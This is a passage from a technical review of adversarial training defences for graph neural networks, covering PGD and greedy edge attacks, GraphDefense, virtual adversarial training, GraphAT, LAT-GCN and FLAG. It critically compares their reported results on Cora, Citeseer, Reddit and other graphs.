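The two sides are equal if the loss has a saddle point, which is a pair of weights and perturbation where neither player gains by changing only their own choice. A saddle point is guaranteed, under mild conditions, when the loss is convex in the weights and concave in the perturbation, but Xu and colleagues point out that a GCN's loss has neither property.

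A network therefore can't become robust by training to completion against one fixed attacked graph. In the toy case, a defender facing perturbation 2 would move to weights B, the attacker would switch to perturbation 1, the defender would go back to weights A, and so on for ever. Recomputing the attack before every small weight update is meant to prevent this, but without a saddle point the process isn't guaranteed to settle on the best weights.

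### Results on Cora and Citeseer

Xu and colleagues trained on 140 labelled nodes for Cora and 120 for Citeseer and tested on 1,000 nodes of each graph. They averaged the error over five random splits. The training and test attacks both used the cross-entropy version of PGD with a budget of 5% of the edges.

| | Cora, clean | Cora, attacked | Citeseer, clean | Citeseer, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
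| Ordinary training | 18.2% | 28.0% | 28.9% | 36.0% |
| Adversarial training | 18.1% | 22.0% | 28.7% | 32.2% |

The attack added 9.8 points of error to the ordinary network on Cora and 3.9 points to the adversarially trained one. On Citeseer it added 7.1 and 3.5 points. Adversarial training removed more than half of this added error on both graphs and hardly changed the clean error. The differences in added error are much larger than the variation between splits, where standard deviations were 0.4 points or less. In 2019 this was a much better result than random edge dropping had given, although the two studies used attacks too different to compare directly.

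A network might do well in this test only because it has learned to resist one attack algorithm. Xu and colleagues also tested the defence against the margin version of PGD and the greedy attack, and found that it helped against both. However, all of these attacks are fairly similar because they follow gradients of the same network.

Several members of the group soon looked for something faster. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Towards an Efficient and General Framework of Robust Training*, dropped the fractional edges, the bisection and the sampling. Their greedy attack computes the gradient for every pair, flips a batch of the most promising ones outright, and repeats until it has used up the budget. It did less damage to an undefended GCN on Cora than PGD, with an error of 25.8% against 28.0%. Yet it was almost as good for training:

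| Test on Cora | Undefended | Trained with the greedy attack | Trained with PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean graph | 18.2% | 18.1% | 18.0% |
| Greedy attack | 25.8% | 20.4% | 20.8% |
| PGD attack | 28.0% | 22.7% | 22.0% |

Each network did slightly better against the attack it had trained on, but most of the protection carried over to the other attack. Based on these results, a training attack doesn't have to be the strongest available. The greedy version also ran on PubMed, but PGD did not.

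### Attacks larger than the training budget

A defender has to choose a training budget without knowing how many edges a real attacker will change. Xu and colleagues trained networks on Cora with budgets from 0% to 20% and attacked each one with the same range of budgets. The table gives the error in per cent, with the undefended network in the first row.

| Training budget | Clean graph | 5% attack | 10% attack | 15% attack | 20% attack |
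|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.1 | 27.9 | 32.7 | 36.7 | 40.2 |
| 5% | 18.2 | 22.0 | 32.1 | 36.2 | 40.1 |
| 10% | 19.0 | 23.9 | 26.4 | 33.4 | 36.3 |
| 15% | 20.2 | 24.8 | 27.7 | 29.7 | 36.3 |
| 20% | 21.3 | 26.5 | 31.0 | 32.9 | 33.5 |

At every attack budget above zero, the network trained at that budget has the lowest error, six or seven percentage points below the undefended network's. The protection shrinks when the attack exceeds the trained budget, and the network trained at 5% loses almost all of it. That network misclassifies 32.1% of nodes under a 10% attack, against 32.7% for the undefended network, and the two are level at 20%. The network trained at 10% holds up better. Its error is 3.3 points lower than the undefended network's under a 15% attack and 3.9 points lower under a 20% attack, a little over half of its advantage at 10%.

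When the attack budget doubles from 5% to 10%, the network trained at 5% loses ten points, while the undefended network loses only five. The trained network may withstand any 271 changes and fail soon after. Or training may instead have made the 5% attack search badly, in which case a better attack with the same budget would do more damage. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because it tests the network with the same attack used in training. The sharp drop suggests that the extra hidden units contributed little to the robustness, since they would presumably have helped at 10% as well.

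Training with the largest budget, 20%, does not solve the problem either. The error on the clean graph rises from 18.1% to 21.3%. Under a 5% attack, the network misclassifies 26.5% of nodes, which is only 1.4 points better than an undefended network and 4.5 points worse than the network trained at 5%. A 20% perturbation changes more than a thousand edges on Cora, and a network trained on so much corruption probably relies less on edges in general, including the correct ones.

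Xu and colleagues recommended training at 10%. Compared with training at 5%, this does 0.8 points worse on the clean graph and 1.9 points worse under a 5% attack, but 5.7 points better under a 10% attack.

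## GraphDefense: pseudo-labels for graphs with few labelled nodes

In 2019, Wang and colleagues built a defence, GraphDefense, around pseudo-labels, which Xu and colleagues' code uses as one step. They argued that adversarial training with few labels leaves most of the graph unperturbed, and that pseudo-labels solve this. On Cora, GraphDefense raised accuracy under attack from 41% to 69%. But they labelled about three times as many Cora nodes as usual, so the result is weak evidence about graphs with few labels.

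### How far the training attack reaches

The training attack ignores a pair of nodes if both are more than two hops from every labelled node, so it leaves out more of the graph when fewer nodes are labelled. If nodes are labelled at random at Cora's usual rate of 5.2%, and a node has ten others within two hops, the chance that none of the ten is labelled is 0.948¹⁰, or about 59%.

| Label rate | Where it occurs | Chance that none of the ten has a label |
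|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | PubMed, usual split | 97% |
| 1% | Low-label tests on Cora | 90% |
| 5.2% | Cora, usual split | 59% |
| 15% | GraphDefense's tests on Cora and Citeseer | 20% |

With 20 nodes in reach instead of ten, the chance at Cora's usual rate falls to about a third.

Dai, Jin and colleagues (2022) counted the unlabelled nodes within two hops of a labelled node on three real graphs in *Towards Robust Graph Neural Networks for Noisy Graphs with Sparse Labels*. With 1% of Cora labelled, only 212 of roughly 2,460 unlabelled nodes were that close. The counts are approximate. For Citeseer, one part of the paper implies about 8% of nodes and another implies about 20%. Once the label rate passed 10%, most nodes were within two hops of a label on all three graphs.

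### The training procedure

GraphDefense first trains an ordinary GCN on the labelled nodes and uses its predictions as pseudo-labels. In each later round, the algorithm draws two random groups of nodes, one to attack and one to leave alone. It perturbs the adjacency matrix to raise the loss on the first group, then retrains the network to reduce

J = Σ ℓ(yᵢ, zᵢ) + α Σ ℓ(ŷⱼ, zⱼ)

The first sum runs over the labelled nodes and the second over both sampled groups. z is the network's output for a node on the perturbed graph, y is a true label and ŷ is a pseudo-label. The weight α sets how much a pseudo-label counts compared with a true label.

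The second sum can include nodes anywhere in the graph, so the attack now has a gradient to follow even far from nodes with true labels. But some pseudo-labels are wrong. In Wang and colleagues' tests, an ordinary GCN classified 84% of Cora nodes and 74% of Citeseer nodes correctly, so roughly one pseudo-label in six was wrong on Cora and one in four on Citeseer. At such a node, the attack raises the loss by moving the prediction away from the wrong class, possibly towards the right one. The next weight update then trains the network to keep predicting the wrong class.

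*Certifiable Robustness and Robust Training for Graph Convolutional Networks* (2019) uses unlabelled nodes more cautiously, only to make predictions robust and never as extra examples of a class. One of its objections is to soft pseudo-labels, which train the new network to match the first network's probabilities. If the first network's prediction for a node was uncertain, the new network is trained to reproduce that uncertainty even if it could do better. GraphDefense avoids this by giving each node a single class, but it then treats uncertain predictions the same as confident ones.

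The loss that Wang and colleagues define also has a problem. They take ℓ to be the highest class score minus the score of the node's label or pseudo-label, so ℓ and its gradient are both zero whenever the network already predicts that class. In the first round, every pseudo-label matches the network's prediction, so an attack on this loss could not start. A simpler version of their algorithm avoids this by using cross-entropy, and the main version presumably does something similar in practice.

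### Perturbations that aren't real edges

GraphDefense keeps its fractional edges, whereas Xu and colleagues' attack converts them back to whole ones. The entries of the perturbed matrix A′ can be fractional, greater than one or negative. A negative entry makes the network subtract a neighbour's features instead of adding them, which no real edge can do. Wang and colleagues reasoned that only a real attacker has to produce a valid graph, so the defender can search a larger space.

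The adjacency matrix has two entries for each pair of nodes, and a gradient step may change them by different amounts. The algorithm therefore mixes A′ with its transpose:

A′ ← βA′ + (1 − β)A′ᵀ

If the two entries for a pair are 0.8 and 0.2, β = 0.5 makes both 0.5. With β = 0.7 they become 0.62 and 0.38, so the matrix is still not symmetric. Wang and colleagues don't report their values of β or α, or the size of the perturbation they allowed in training.

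For comparison, they trained a discrete version that flips whole edges. It uses the gradient to find the most damaging edge addition and deletion, then makes whichever change has the larger gradient. Both versions need a gradient for every pair of nodes.

### Results on Cora and Citeseer

Wang and colleagues used 15% of the nodes for training, 35% for validation and 50% for testing. In the group attack, the attacker targeted 100 nodes together and could change 100 edges on Cora or 70 on Citeseer, which has fewer edges per node. In the single-node attack, the attacker changed one edge for each target. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

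| Training | Cora, clean | Cora, group | Cora, single | Citeseer, clean | Citeseer, group | Citeseer, single |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.5 | 40.8 | 37.0 | 74.3 | 39.6 | 44.0 |
| Edge dropping | 83.4 | 47.4 | 37.4 | 74.1 | 41.0 | 45.2 |
| Discrete adversarial training | 83.0 | 49.2 | 55.4 | 73.9 | 40.4 | 55.2 |
| GraphDefense | 84.9 | 69.2 | 54.0 | 74.1 | 62.8 | 63.2 |

Under the group attack, the ordinary network lost 44 points on Cora and the GraphDefense network lost 16. On Citeseer the losses were 35 and 11 points. GraphDefense therefore prevented about two-thirds of the loss on both graphs, with almost no change in clean accuracy. The discrete version did much worse against group attacks and was no better than edge dropping on Citeseer.

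In the single-node attack on Cora, the discrete version was 1.4 points more accurate than GraphDefense. Wang and colleagues suggested that training on whole edges suits this kind of attack, but then the discrete version should also have won on Citeseer, where GraphDefense led by eight points. Chance is a simpler explanation for the Cora result. All the accuracies under attack are multiples of 0.2%, which would fit tests on 500 nodes, and a gap of a point or two means little with so few nodes.

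The gains were largest for nodes with few edges. On Citeseer, GraphDefense multiplied the accuracy of nodes with two edges by about six under the group attack and by about three under the single-node attack. These ratios are large partly because such nodes have very low accuracy without a defence. Under the group attack, edge dropping and discrete training lowered accuracy for nodes with some of the higher numbers of edges.

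### What produced the gain

The 69.2% on Cora is the best result from eight combinations of group sizes. The table gives the percentage accuracy after the attack for each combination.

| Nodes attacked in training | 100 clean nodes | 200 clean | 300 clean | 400 clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.4 | 69.2 | 61.6 | 62.2 |
| 200 | 52.2 | 54.0 | 55.5 | 55.0 |

Wang and colleagues don't report choosing the combination on separate nodes, so 69.2% is probably somewhat optimistic. The other settings with 100 attacked nodes beat the discrete version's 49.2% by at least 12 points, but with 200 attacked nodes the advantage shrinks to between three and six points. The number of attacked nodes seems to matter more than the ratio of attacked to clean nodes, to which they attributed the differences. At the same ratio, 100 attacked and 200 clean nodes gave 69.2%, while 200 attacked and 400 clean nodes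 gave 55.0%.

It also isn't clear how much the pseudo-labels contributed. The discrete version also computes its attack from pseudo-labels. If it trained on them too, the 20-point gap between the two methods on Cora comes from the continuous perturbations. If it trained only on true labels, the methods differ in both their perturbations and their training labels, and we can't tell how much each difference contributed to the gap. Wang and colleagues did not test pseudo-labels without an attack, although self-training alone was later found to explain most of the gain in Xu and colleagues' set-up.

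It is also unclear whether the test attack was adaptive. Wang and colleagues call the attacks white-box, but they don't specify the algorithm or say whether they recomputed the edge changes for each defended network. If they recomputed them, the test was adaptive in the basic sense, because GraphDefense changes only the weights and adds no component for an attacker to work around. If they reused changes computed against the ordinary GCN, part of the apparent robustness could come from attacking a network the changes weren't designed for. They report no results for a second attack algorithm, which would have been a useful check in either case.

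### GraphSAGE on Reddit

Reddit's adjacency matrix has about 54 billion entries, too many for the procedure above. Wang and colleagues therefore switched to GraphSAGE with GCN-style averaging, which works on a batch of nodes and a sample of their neighbours. The network's output is

A₁ σ(A₂ X W₁) W₂

where A₁ links the nodes in the batch to their sampled neighbours and A₂ links those neighbours to their own. Both matrices are small enough to perturb. They also tried perturbing the features instead of the edges, which is faster because each batch needs only one value per node and feature.

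They attacked groups of 128 nodes, with the following accuracy in per cent:

| Training | Clean | 50 edges | 100 edges | 150 edges | 200 edges | 300 edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.2 | 80.0 | 69.5 | 56.9 | 47.8 | 35.3 |
| Perturbed edges | 91.9 | 83.9 | 80.2 | 78.3 | 76.3 | 69.7 |
| Perturbed features | 86.4 | 84.1 | 82.8 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 68.0 |

With 300 changed edges, both defences nearly doubled the ordinary network's accuracy. Under the lightest attack they gained only about four points, less than feature training lost on the clean graph. The figures are all multiples of 1/640, consistent with five groups of 128. At 300 edges the two defences differ by about 11 nodes out of 640, so they are practically tied under attack. On the clean graph they differ by 35 nodes, which is harder to attribute to chance.

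The damage to the ordinary network is surprisingly large. Three hundred changes to 128 targets is about 2.3 per target, and posts in this version of the graph average about 100 links. In the simple averaging model, each added neighbour would have to score about 43 times as strongly against the true class as a typical neighbour scores for it. A likely explanation is that the attack changed the sampled lists in A₁ and A₂, where each neighbour has much more weight than in the full graph. A real attacker can add links to a post but can't normally choose which of them the network samples.

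The Reddit test is supposed to be inductive. Wang and colleagues write that this makes their pseudo-label framework important there, because adversarial training would otherwise hardly reach the test nodes. That suggests they gave the test posts pseudo-labels, in which case the posts were in the training graph and the test wasn't inductive. If they did hide the test posts, nearly all the nodes left for training had true labels, so pseudo-labels could add little. It is unclear from the paper which happened. Gosch and colleagues, who presented their 2023 study as the first of adversarial training in the inductive setting, left GraphDefense out of their table of earlier work.

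Wang and colleagues trained on 65% of the posts in the Reddit experiment, so they never tested the method on a large graph with few labelled nodes.

### Can feature changes replace edge changes?

To justify training on features, Wang and colleagues claimed that perturbing features covers every small change to the edges. They argued this for a GCN without σ, whose output is Â²XW, where W is the product of the two weight matrices. Suppose an edge change turns Â into Â + E. A feature change δ has the same effect if

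Â²(X + δ) = (Â + E)²X

Multiplying both sides by the inverse of Â twice gives their formula, slightly rearranged:

δ = Â⁻²(Â + E)²X − X

This only works if Â has an inverse, and it has none for a graph of just two linked nodes. Each node has degree 2 with its self-link, so all four entries of Â are 1/2 and both nodes get the average of the two feature values. If the values are 1 and −1, both outputs are 0. Deleting the edge changes the outputs to 1 and −1, which no feature change can do while the edge is in place, because both nodes always receive the same average. The same problem arises in a larger graph whenever two linked nodes share all their other neighbours, since their rows in Â are then identical.

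Even when the inverse exists, the feature change can be very large. Suppose three papers form a chain and have feature values 1, 1 and −1. Here Â is invertible. Deleting the edge between the second and third papers changes the outputs from about 0.59, 0.44 and 0.09 to 1, 1 and −1. To get the same outputs with the edge in place, the attacker would have to change the features by −9.2, +20.0 and −15.2. Averaging twice evens out differences between neighbours, so recreating the contrast takes extreme feature values of opposite sign. Training against small feature changes therefore doesn't cover this single deletion.

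The experimental results are also mixed. On Reddit, feature training did about as well as edge training against edge attacks. On Cora it kept only 51% accuracy, compared with GraphDefense's 69%. Wang and colleagues suggested that the type of data might matter, because Reddit's features are continuous and Cora's are zeros and ones. Feature training may well be a useful approximation that takes less computation, but the algebra doesn't show that it is equivalent to edge training, even for the linear network.

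### Tests with fewer labels

In *When Does Self-Supervision Help Graph Convolutional Networks?*, You, Chen and colleagues (2020) ran the low-label test that Wang and colleagues had not. They used the same pseudo-label scheme with the usual 140 labelled nodes on Cora and 120 on Citeseer. After training, they attacked one node at a time with Nettack. They allowed two changes per target in both training and the main test.

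They also added a feature completion task to adversarial training. The network reconstructs a node's hidden features from those of its neighbours, which needs no class labels. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Graph and training | Clean | Edges attacked | Features attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, ordinary | 80.6 | 28.7 | 44.1 | 8.2 |
| Cora, adversarial | 80.2 | 54.6 | 75.3 | 39.1 |
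| Cora, adversarial with feature completion | 79.6 | 59.1 | 76.0 | 47.1 |
| Citeseer, ordinary | 71.1 | 13.7 | 22.1 | 3.1 |
| Citeseer, adversarial | 70.0 | 39.3 | 63.1 | 26.2 |
| Citeseer, adversarial with feature completion | 70.0 | 40.4 | 63.5 | 27.2 |

Adversarial training with pseudo-labels raised accuracy under edge attacks by about 26 points on both graphs and lowered accuracy on the clean graph by at most about one point. This is much better evidence for the method at low label rates than the original experiments. Feature completion added another four or five points against edge attacks on Cora, but only about one on Citeseer. But You and colleagues also kept the test nodes in the training graph, so their pseudo-labels could leak information about the clean test nodes. Gosch and colleagues later avoided this by hiding the test nodes and giving pseudo-labels only to training nodes,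 and adversarial training still improved a GCN's accuracy under attack with 20 labels per class.

Pseudo-labels get worse as true labels become scarcer, which is when the method relies on them most. For PubMed, You and colleagues list a GCN's clean accuracy as 79.1% at the usual 0.3% label rate, 67.5% at 0.1% and 51.1% at 0.03%. At the lowest rate, about half of such a network's pseudo-labels would be wrong. Wrong labels may also be harder to detect when there are few labels to compare. *Identifying and Correcting Label Noise for Robust GNNs via Influence Contradiction* (2026) varied the label rate from 0.5% to 2% with 20% of the labels wrong. RTGNN, an earlier method that treats a high loss as a sign of a wrong label, had notably low accuracy at 0.5%. The study corrupted labels but not edges.

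Dai, Jin and colleagues varied the label rate under an edge attack, but they studied poisoning and did not include adversarial training. They compared an ordinary GCN, self-training and their own method, RS-GNN. RS-GNN uses node features to predict which nodes should be linked, then weakens or removes suspicious edges and adds new ones between similar nodes, which brings more nodes within reach of a label. On Cora with 1% of nodes labelled, the new edges raised the number of unlabelled nodes within reach from 212 to 1,383.

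The table gives percentage accuracy on Cora at that label rate. Random noise amounted to 30% of the edges, and Metattack's budget was 15%. For the last column, Dai, Jin and colleagues used Nettack on 15% of the nodes.

| Method | Clean | Random noise | Metattack | Nettack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 65.5 | 59.2 | 26.8 | 45.3 |
| Self-training | 67.9 | 63.1 | 29.6 | 46.7 |
| RS-GNN | 75.3 | 71.8 | 70.8 | 67.8 |

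Self-training added about four points under random noise but only one to three under the two attacks. In a poisoning attack, the network that produces the pseudo-labels has learned from the corrupted graph, so its mistakes carry over into the pseudo-labels. GraphDefense doesn't have this problem because it assumes the graph is clean during training. But even on the clean graph, the GCN misclassified about a third of the nodes at this label rate.

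When Dai, Jin and colleagues raised the label rate from 1% to 6%, all the methods generally improved. By 6%, RS-GNN's lead was marginal on the unattacked graph but still large under Metattack. Extra labels therefore provided most of the benefit of RS-GNN's cleaned graph when there was no attack, but they did not undo the damage from the edges Metattack added.

Pseudo-labels don't always have to be correct to be useful against poisoning. In *Kernel-Complexity Edge Sanitization for Training-Free Defense against Structural Graph Attacks*, Jia, Ma and colleagues (2026) group nodes by their averaged features and use the group numbers as pseudo-labels to score how strongly each edge affects a measure of the graph's complexity. They then remove the highest-scoring edges. On Cora, with a Metattack budget of 25%, accuracy stayed between 79.9% and 81.3% whether they formed two groups or 30. Mistakes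 are more harmful in GraphDefense because it trains directly on its pseudo-labels, whereas this method only uses them to help rank edges and still trains the network on true labels.

Another approach is to get better pseudo-labels from very few true ones. Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, because they divide the labelled nodes into separate sets and train one network on each. The networks then vote, which limits the harm from a falsified label because it can affect only one vote. If 60 of 80 networks choose one class and 15 the runner-up, an attacker has to change more than 22 labels to overturn the result. This guarantee is proven, unlike the measured accuracies above, but it covers poisoning and not evasion.

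With 80 networks, each had only about ten labels to learn from. On clean Cora-ML data, their vote was right for only about 40% of nodes, compared with 79% for a single GCN trained on all the labels. Pseudo-labels raised the vote's accuracy to about 80%. To produce them, Gosch, Chen and colleagues first used label propagation, which repeatedly averages class scores over neighbours while pulling the labelled nodes back towards their known classes. They kept the highest-scoring nodes of each class as pseudo-labels, then trained a GCN on the enlarged set and added its most confident predictions.

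Starting with label propagation generally worked better than starting with the GCN. Label propagation has no weights to learn, so it can produce good pseudo-labels from ten examples, while a GCN needs more. GraphDefense gets all its pseudo-labels from a GCN trained on the true labels alone. At very low label rates, it might do better if it started with label propagation, though this would only help on homophilic graphs.

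## Training against perturbed node features

A graph convolutional network can take any real value as a feature, so a training algorithm can follow the gradient without the rounding and sampling that edge attacks need. Researchers usually scale Cora's word features so that each paper's entries add up to one. A paper with 20 words then has 20 entries of 0.05, and a perturbation might raise one of them to 0.053. The algorithm stores one perturbation value for each feature of each node. That is 3.9 million values for Cora, about the same as its number of node pairs, and 22 million for ogbn-arxiv, which has 14 billion node pairs.

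Wang and colleagues claimed that training on perturbed features is equivalent to training on perturbed edges, but the best-known feature methods were designed at least partly to raise accuracy on the clean graph by preventing overfitting. Higher clean accuracy doesn't necessarily make a network harder to attack. Replacing one word in the 20-word paper moves its feature vector by about 0.07, more than twice the size of the perturbations in some of these methods. Few of the studies measured performance under attack well, although that is what matters for a defence.

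### Keeping the network's own predictions stable

Virtual adversarial training (VAT) comes from work on images and text. It penalises the network if a small change to the input changes its prediction, whether or not the prediction is correct, so it needs no labels. The penalty at a node is

KL(p(X) ‖ p(X + r)), with r chosen to maximise it subject to ‖r‖ ≤ ε

where p(X) is the network's current list of class probabilities for the node and r is the perturbation. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two such lists are. It is Σ p ln(p/q), summed over the classes, where p and q are the two probabilities for a class. If the perturbation changes a two-class prediction from 90% and 10% to 60% and 40%, the penalty is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.4), or about 0.23.

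VAT cannot find r from the gradient at zero perturbation, because the divergence there is zero, its lowest possible value, and so its gradient is also zero. It therefore first takes a tiny step in a random direction, computes the gradient g there, and sets r = εg/‖g‖. Near zero the divergence is roughly quadratic, so g points more towards the directions in which the prediction is most sensitive. If the divergence curves four times as steeply in one direction as in another, a random step with equal components in both gives an r whose component in the first direction is four times as large.

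On a graph, the perturbation for one node covers the features of every node within two hops. If the algorithm does this for all nodes at once, the perturbations overlap, and each paper's features receive the sum of changes aimed at many different papers. The sum may exceed ε and is no longer the worst case for any of them. Deng, Dong and Zhu (2019), in *Batch Virtual Adversarial Training for Graph Convolutional Networks*, proposed two solutions. S-BVAT picks 100 random nodes at least five hops apart, so that their two-hop neighbourhoods don't overlap, and perturbs only those neighbourhoods. O-BVAT perturbs all the nodes together. It takes ten gradient steps to find the matrix R that maximises

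(average KL over all nodes) − γ‖R‖²

where the second term keeps the perturbation small. Either penalty is then added to the usual loss on labelled nodes, along with a term that rewards confident predictions. On an ordinary GCN, both versions found perturbations that changed the predictions more than those from plain VAT, which supports the explanation about overlap.

The table gives clean accuracy in per cent, averaged over ten runs. NELL is a knowledge graph with 65,755 nodes.

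| Training | Cora | Citeseer | PubMed | NELL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label rate | 5.2 | 3.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Ordinary GCN | 81.5 | 70.3 | 79.0 | 66.0 |
| Random noise | 82.3 | 71.4 | 79.2 | 65.9 |
| VAT | 82.8 | 73.0 | 79.5 | 66.0 |
| S-BVAT | 83.4 | 73.1 | 79.6 | 66.0 |
| O-BVAT | 83.6 | 74.0 | 79.9 | 67.1 |

O-BVAT improved on the ordinary GCN by 0.9 to 3.7 points. Random noise alone gave about a third of the gain on Cora and Citeseer. S-BVAT took about 11% longer per pass over the data than ordinary training, while O-BVAT took three times as long as ordinary training.

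To test robustness, Deng and colleagues computed the perturbations again and found that networks trained with each version had lower penalties than an ordinary GCN. This shows that the training reduced the penalty as intended, but they did not measure accuracy under attack, so it doesn't show how many nodes an attacker could still get misclassified. The perturbations were also small. With ε set to 0.03 on Cora, the perturbation for a node's whole neighbourhood was smaller than the change from replacing one word in the 20-word paper.

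### Agreeing with the neighbours

Feng, He and colleagues (2019), in *Graph Adversarial Training*, based a different penalty on the similarity between neighbours, again without labels. Their method, GraphAT, changes a node's features so that its prediction differs as much as possible from its neighbours' predictions, and then trains the network to reduce the difference. The training loss is

(ordinary loss) + β Σᵢ Σⱼ d(f(xᵢ + rᵢ), f(xⱼ))

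where j runs over a few sampled neighbours of node i, and d is a divergence such as KL. The perturbation rᵢ maximises the inner sum subject to ‖rᵢ‖ ≤ ε. A node's prediction normally differs a little from its neighbours' even without a perturbation, so the gradient isn't zero and one gradient computation is enough to find rᵢ. An extended version, GraphVAT, adds the VAT penalty.

| Training (clean accuracy, %) | Citeseer | Cora | NELL |
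|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GCN | 69.3 | 81.4 | 61.2 |
| VAT | 72.4 | 79.3 | 63.3 |
| GraphAT | 73.4 | 82.5 | 62.3 |
| GraphVAT | 73.7 | 82.6 | 64.7 |

GraphVAT's average gain is 3.0 percentage points. The 4.51% improvement that Feng and colleagues report is an average of relative gains. VAT lowered accuracy on Cora by two points in this study but raised it by more than one in Deng and colleagues' experiments. GraphVAT's 64.7% on NELL is also less impressive than it looks, because Deng and colleagues list 66.0% for an ordinary GCN. The two studies describe NELL's features and classes differently, which may explain the gap.

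Unlike Deng and colleagues, Feng and colleagues tested accuracy on perturbed inputs, applying GraphAT's own perturbations, with ε = 0.01, to both networks. The ordinary GCN lost 21.1% of its accuracy on Citeseer and 6.6% on Cora, while GraphAT lost 4.1% and 1.6%. If these losses are relative to the clean accuracies in the table, the GCN fell to about 55% on Citeseer and 76% on Cora, and GraphAT to about 70% and 81%.

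The difference is large, but the test is easy for GraphAT because it was trained on exactly this kind of perturbation. The attack also takes only one gradient step, and that step increases disagreement with the neighbours instead of the number of errors. A real attacker would aim for errors and use many steps.

The penalty could even make some edge attacks easier. If an attacker links a paper to one on another topic, a network trained to give neighbours similar predictions may be more easily misled by the false link. Feng and colleagues didn't test edge attacks, but there is some evidence from heterophilic graphs, where neighbours often do differ. Yang and colleagues tested several methods on seven graphs, and the method they label VAT appears to be Feng and colleagues'. It raised a GCN's clean accuracy on Cora from 87.3% to 88.4%, but lowered it from 50.7% to 27.9% on the heterophilic graph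 Squirrel and from 82.1% to 56.0% on Penn94, a heterophilic social network.

### What label-free losses add when labels are scarce

The VAT penalty can cover every node in the graph, whereas a GCN's weight updates otherwise come only from labelled nodes. *Virtual Adversarial Training on Graph Convolutional Networks in Node Classification* (2019) uses VAT for this reason. When VAT is used as a defence, the training perturbations can therefore reach nodes far from any label, as they do in GraphDefense.

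Wrong predictions do less harm in VAT than in GraphDefense, which uses fixed pseudo-labels. VAT compares the perturbed prediction with the network's current one, so the target for a node changes if training on the true labels of other nodes changes the network's prediction for it. The target also keeps the uncertainty in the prediction. Deng and colleagues' extra term reduces that uncertainty, because it rewards confident predictions at unlabelled nodes whether or not they are right. No label-free penalty can directly correct a wrong prediction. It can only make predictions more stable, including wrong ones.

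O-BVAT gained 2.1 points on Cora and 3.7 on Citeseer, but only 0.9 on PubMed and 1.1 on NELL, which have far fewer labels relative to their size. If the main benefit came from the unlabelled nodes, the gains should have been larger on PubMed and NELL. But the graphs differ in many other ways, so a fair test would vary the label rate on a single graph and measure accuracy under attack. None of these studies did that for VAT or GraphAT.

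### Perturbing the hidden layer

Feature perturbations do not change the edges. Jin and Zhang (2019), in *Latent Adversarial Training of Graph Convolution Networks*, looked for a way to defend against edge changes as well, using little computation. The output of a GCN's first layer, H = σ(ÂXW1), depends on both the features and the edges, so a change to either one changes H. Since H is continuous, an algorithm can perturb it directly. According to the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs* (2020), this avoids the difficulty of perturbing discrete edges and the need to perturb edges and features separately.

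Jin and Zhang's method, LAT-GCN, adds a perturbation ζ to H and penalises the resulting change in the class scores. The second layer is linear up to the softmax, so H cancels out:

Â(H + ζ)W2 − ÂHW2 = ÂζW2

The penalty is the largest possible value of ‖ÂζW2‖² when each node's row of ζ has length at most ε. It needs no labels and covers every node in the graph, including the test nodes.

This simple penalty omits W1, so training can reduce it without making the network more robust. Suppose training doubles every entry of W1 and halves every entry of W2. Every prediction stays the same, since ReLU doubles its output when its input doubles, and an attacker who changes edges or words has the same effect as before. But the penalty falls to a quarter of its previous value. A standard penalty on large weights limits this rescaling but doesn't prevent it.

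The perturbation ζ also does not fully reproduce the effect of an edge change. Adding a real edge changes Â in the second layer too, where the target receives all of its new neighbour's hidden values, but LAT-GCN leaves Â unchanged there. An edge change also has a large effect at a few nodes, whereas ζ is small at every node.

LAT-GCN had higher clean accuracy than a GCN on Cora (82.3% against 81.4%) and Citeseer (72.1% against 70.9%), but slightly lower clean accuracy on PubMed (78.8% against 79.0%). On Cora with 10% of the nodes labelled, accuracy rose as ε increased to about 0.17 and then fell.

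Jin and Zhang also tested the method with Nettack as an evasion attack, on 100 random test nodes at a time. They allowed one to ten changes per target on Cora, and as many changes as the target had edges on four graphs. Nettack succeeded less often against LAT-GCN than against an ordinary GCN, whether it changed only edges or both edges and features. They present the success rates only as plots. These tests are better evidence of robustness than the VAT and GraphAT studies offer, because Nettack is an independent attack and makes whole changes to edges and words. But the attack isn't adaptive, because Nettack chose the changes for both networks on its substitute network. An attack that used LAT-GCN's own gradients might succeed more often.

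### FLAG: one gradient pass for two purposes

In ordinary adversarial training, an attack with three steps computes three gradients to find the perturbation and a fourth to update the weights. Kong, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Optimization as Data Augmentation for Large-scale Graphs*, made the first three do both jobs. A single backward pass through the network can produce the gradient for the features and the gradient for the weights at almost no extra cost. Their method, FLAG, starts from small random noise δ₁ and repeats

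δₜ₊₁ = δₜ + α · sign(gradient of the loss with respect to δₜ)

for M steps, usually three. It saves the weight gradient from each step and then updates the weights once with the average:

θ ← θ − (τ/M) Σₜ ∇θ L(f(X + δₜ), y)

where τ is the learning rate. Suppose a feature has the value 0.200, the initial noise is 0.004, α is 0.01, and the gradient is positive each time. The network then trains on the values 0.204, 0.214 and 0.224, whereas ordinary adversarial training would use only the last and strongest perturbation. Kong and colleagues argue that this variety of sizes makes the perturbations more useful as extra training data. An earlier technique called "free" adversarial training also shares the backward pass, but it updates the weights after every step, so each perturbation is slightly out of date by the time the network trains on it. FLAG avoids this by holding the weights fixed until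 the end.

Unlike the three methods above, FLAG uses the ordinary loss, so it depends on labels. It perturbs unlabelled nodes only because they are neighbours of labelled ones, and it may use larger steps for the unlabelled nodes.

The table gives clean scores with and without FLAG on three large graphs, averaged over ten runs. Scores are accuracy in per cent, except for ogbn-proteins, where they are ROC-AUC. ROC-AUC is the chance, in per cent, that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing scores 50. GAT is a GNN that learns how much weight to give each neighbour, and DeeperGCN is a GNN with many layers.

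| Network | ogbn-products | With FLAG | ogbn-proteins | With FLAG | ogbn-arxiv | With FLAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | – | – | 72.51 | 71.71 | 71.74 | 72.04 |
| GraphSAGE | 78.70 | 79.36 | 77.68 | 76.57 | 71.49 | 72.19 |
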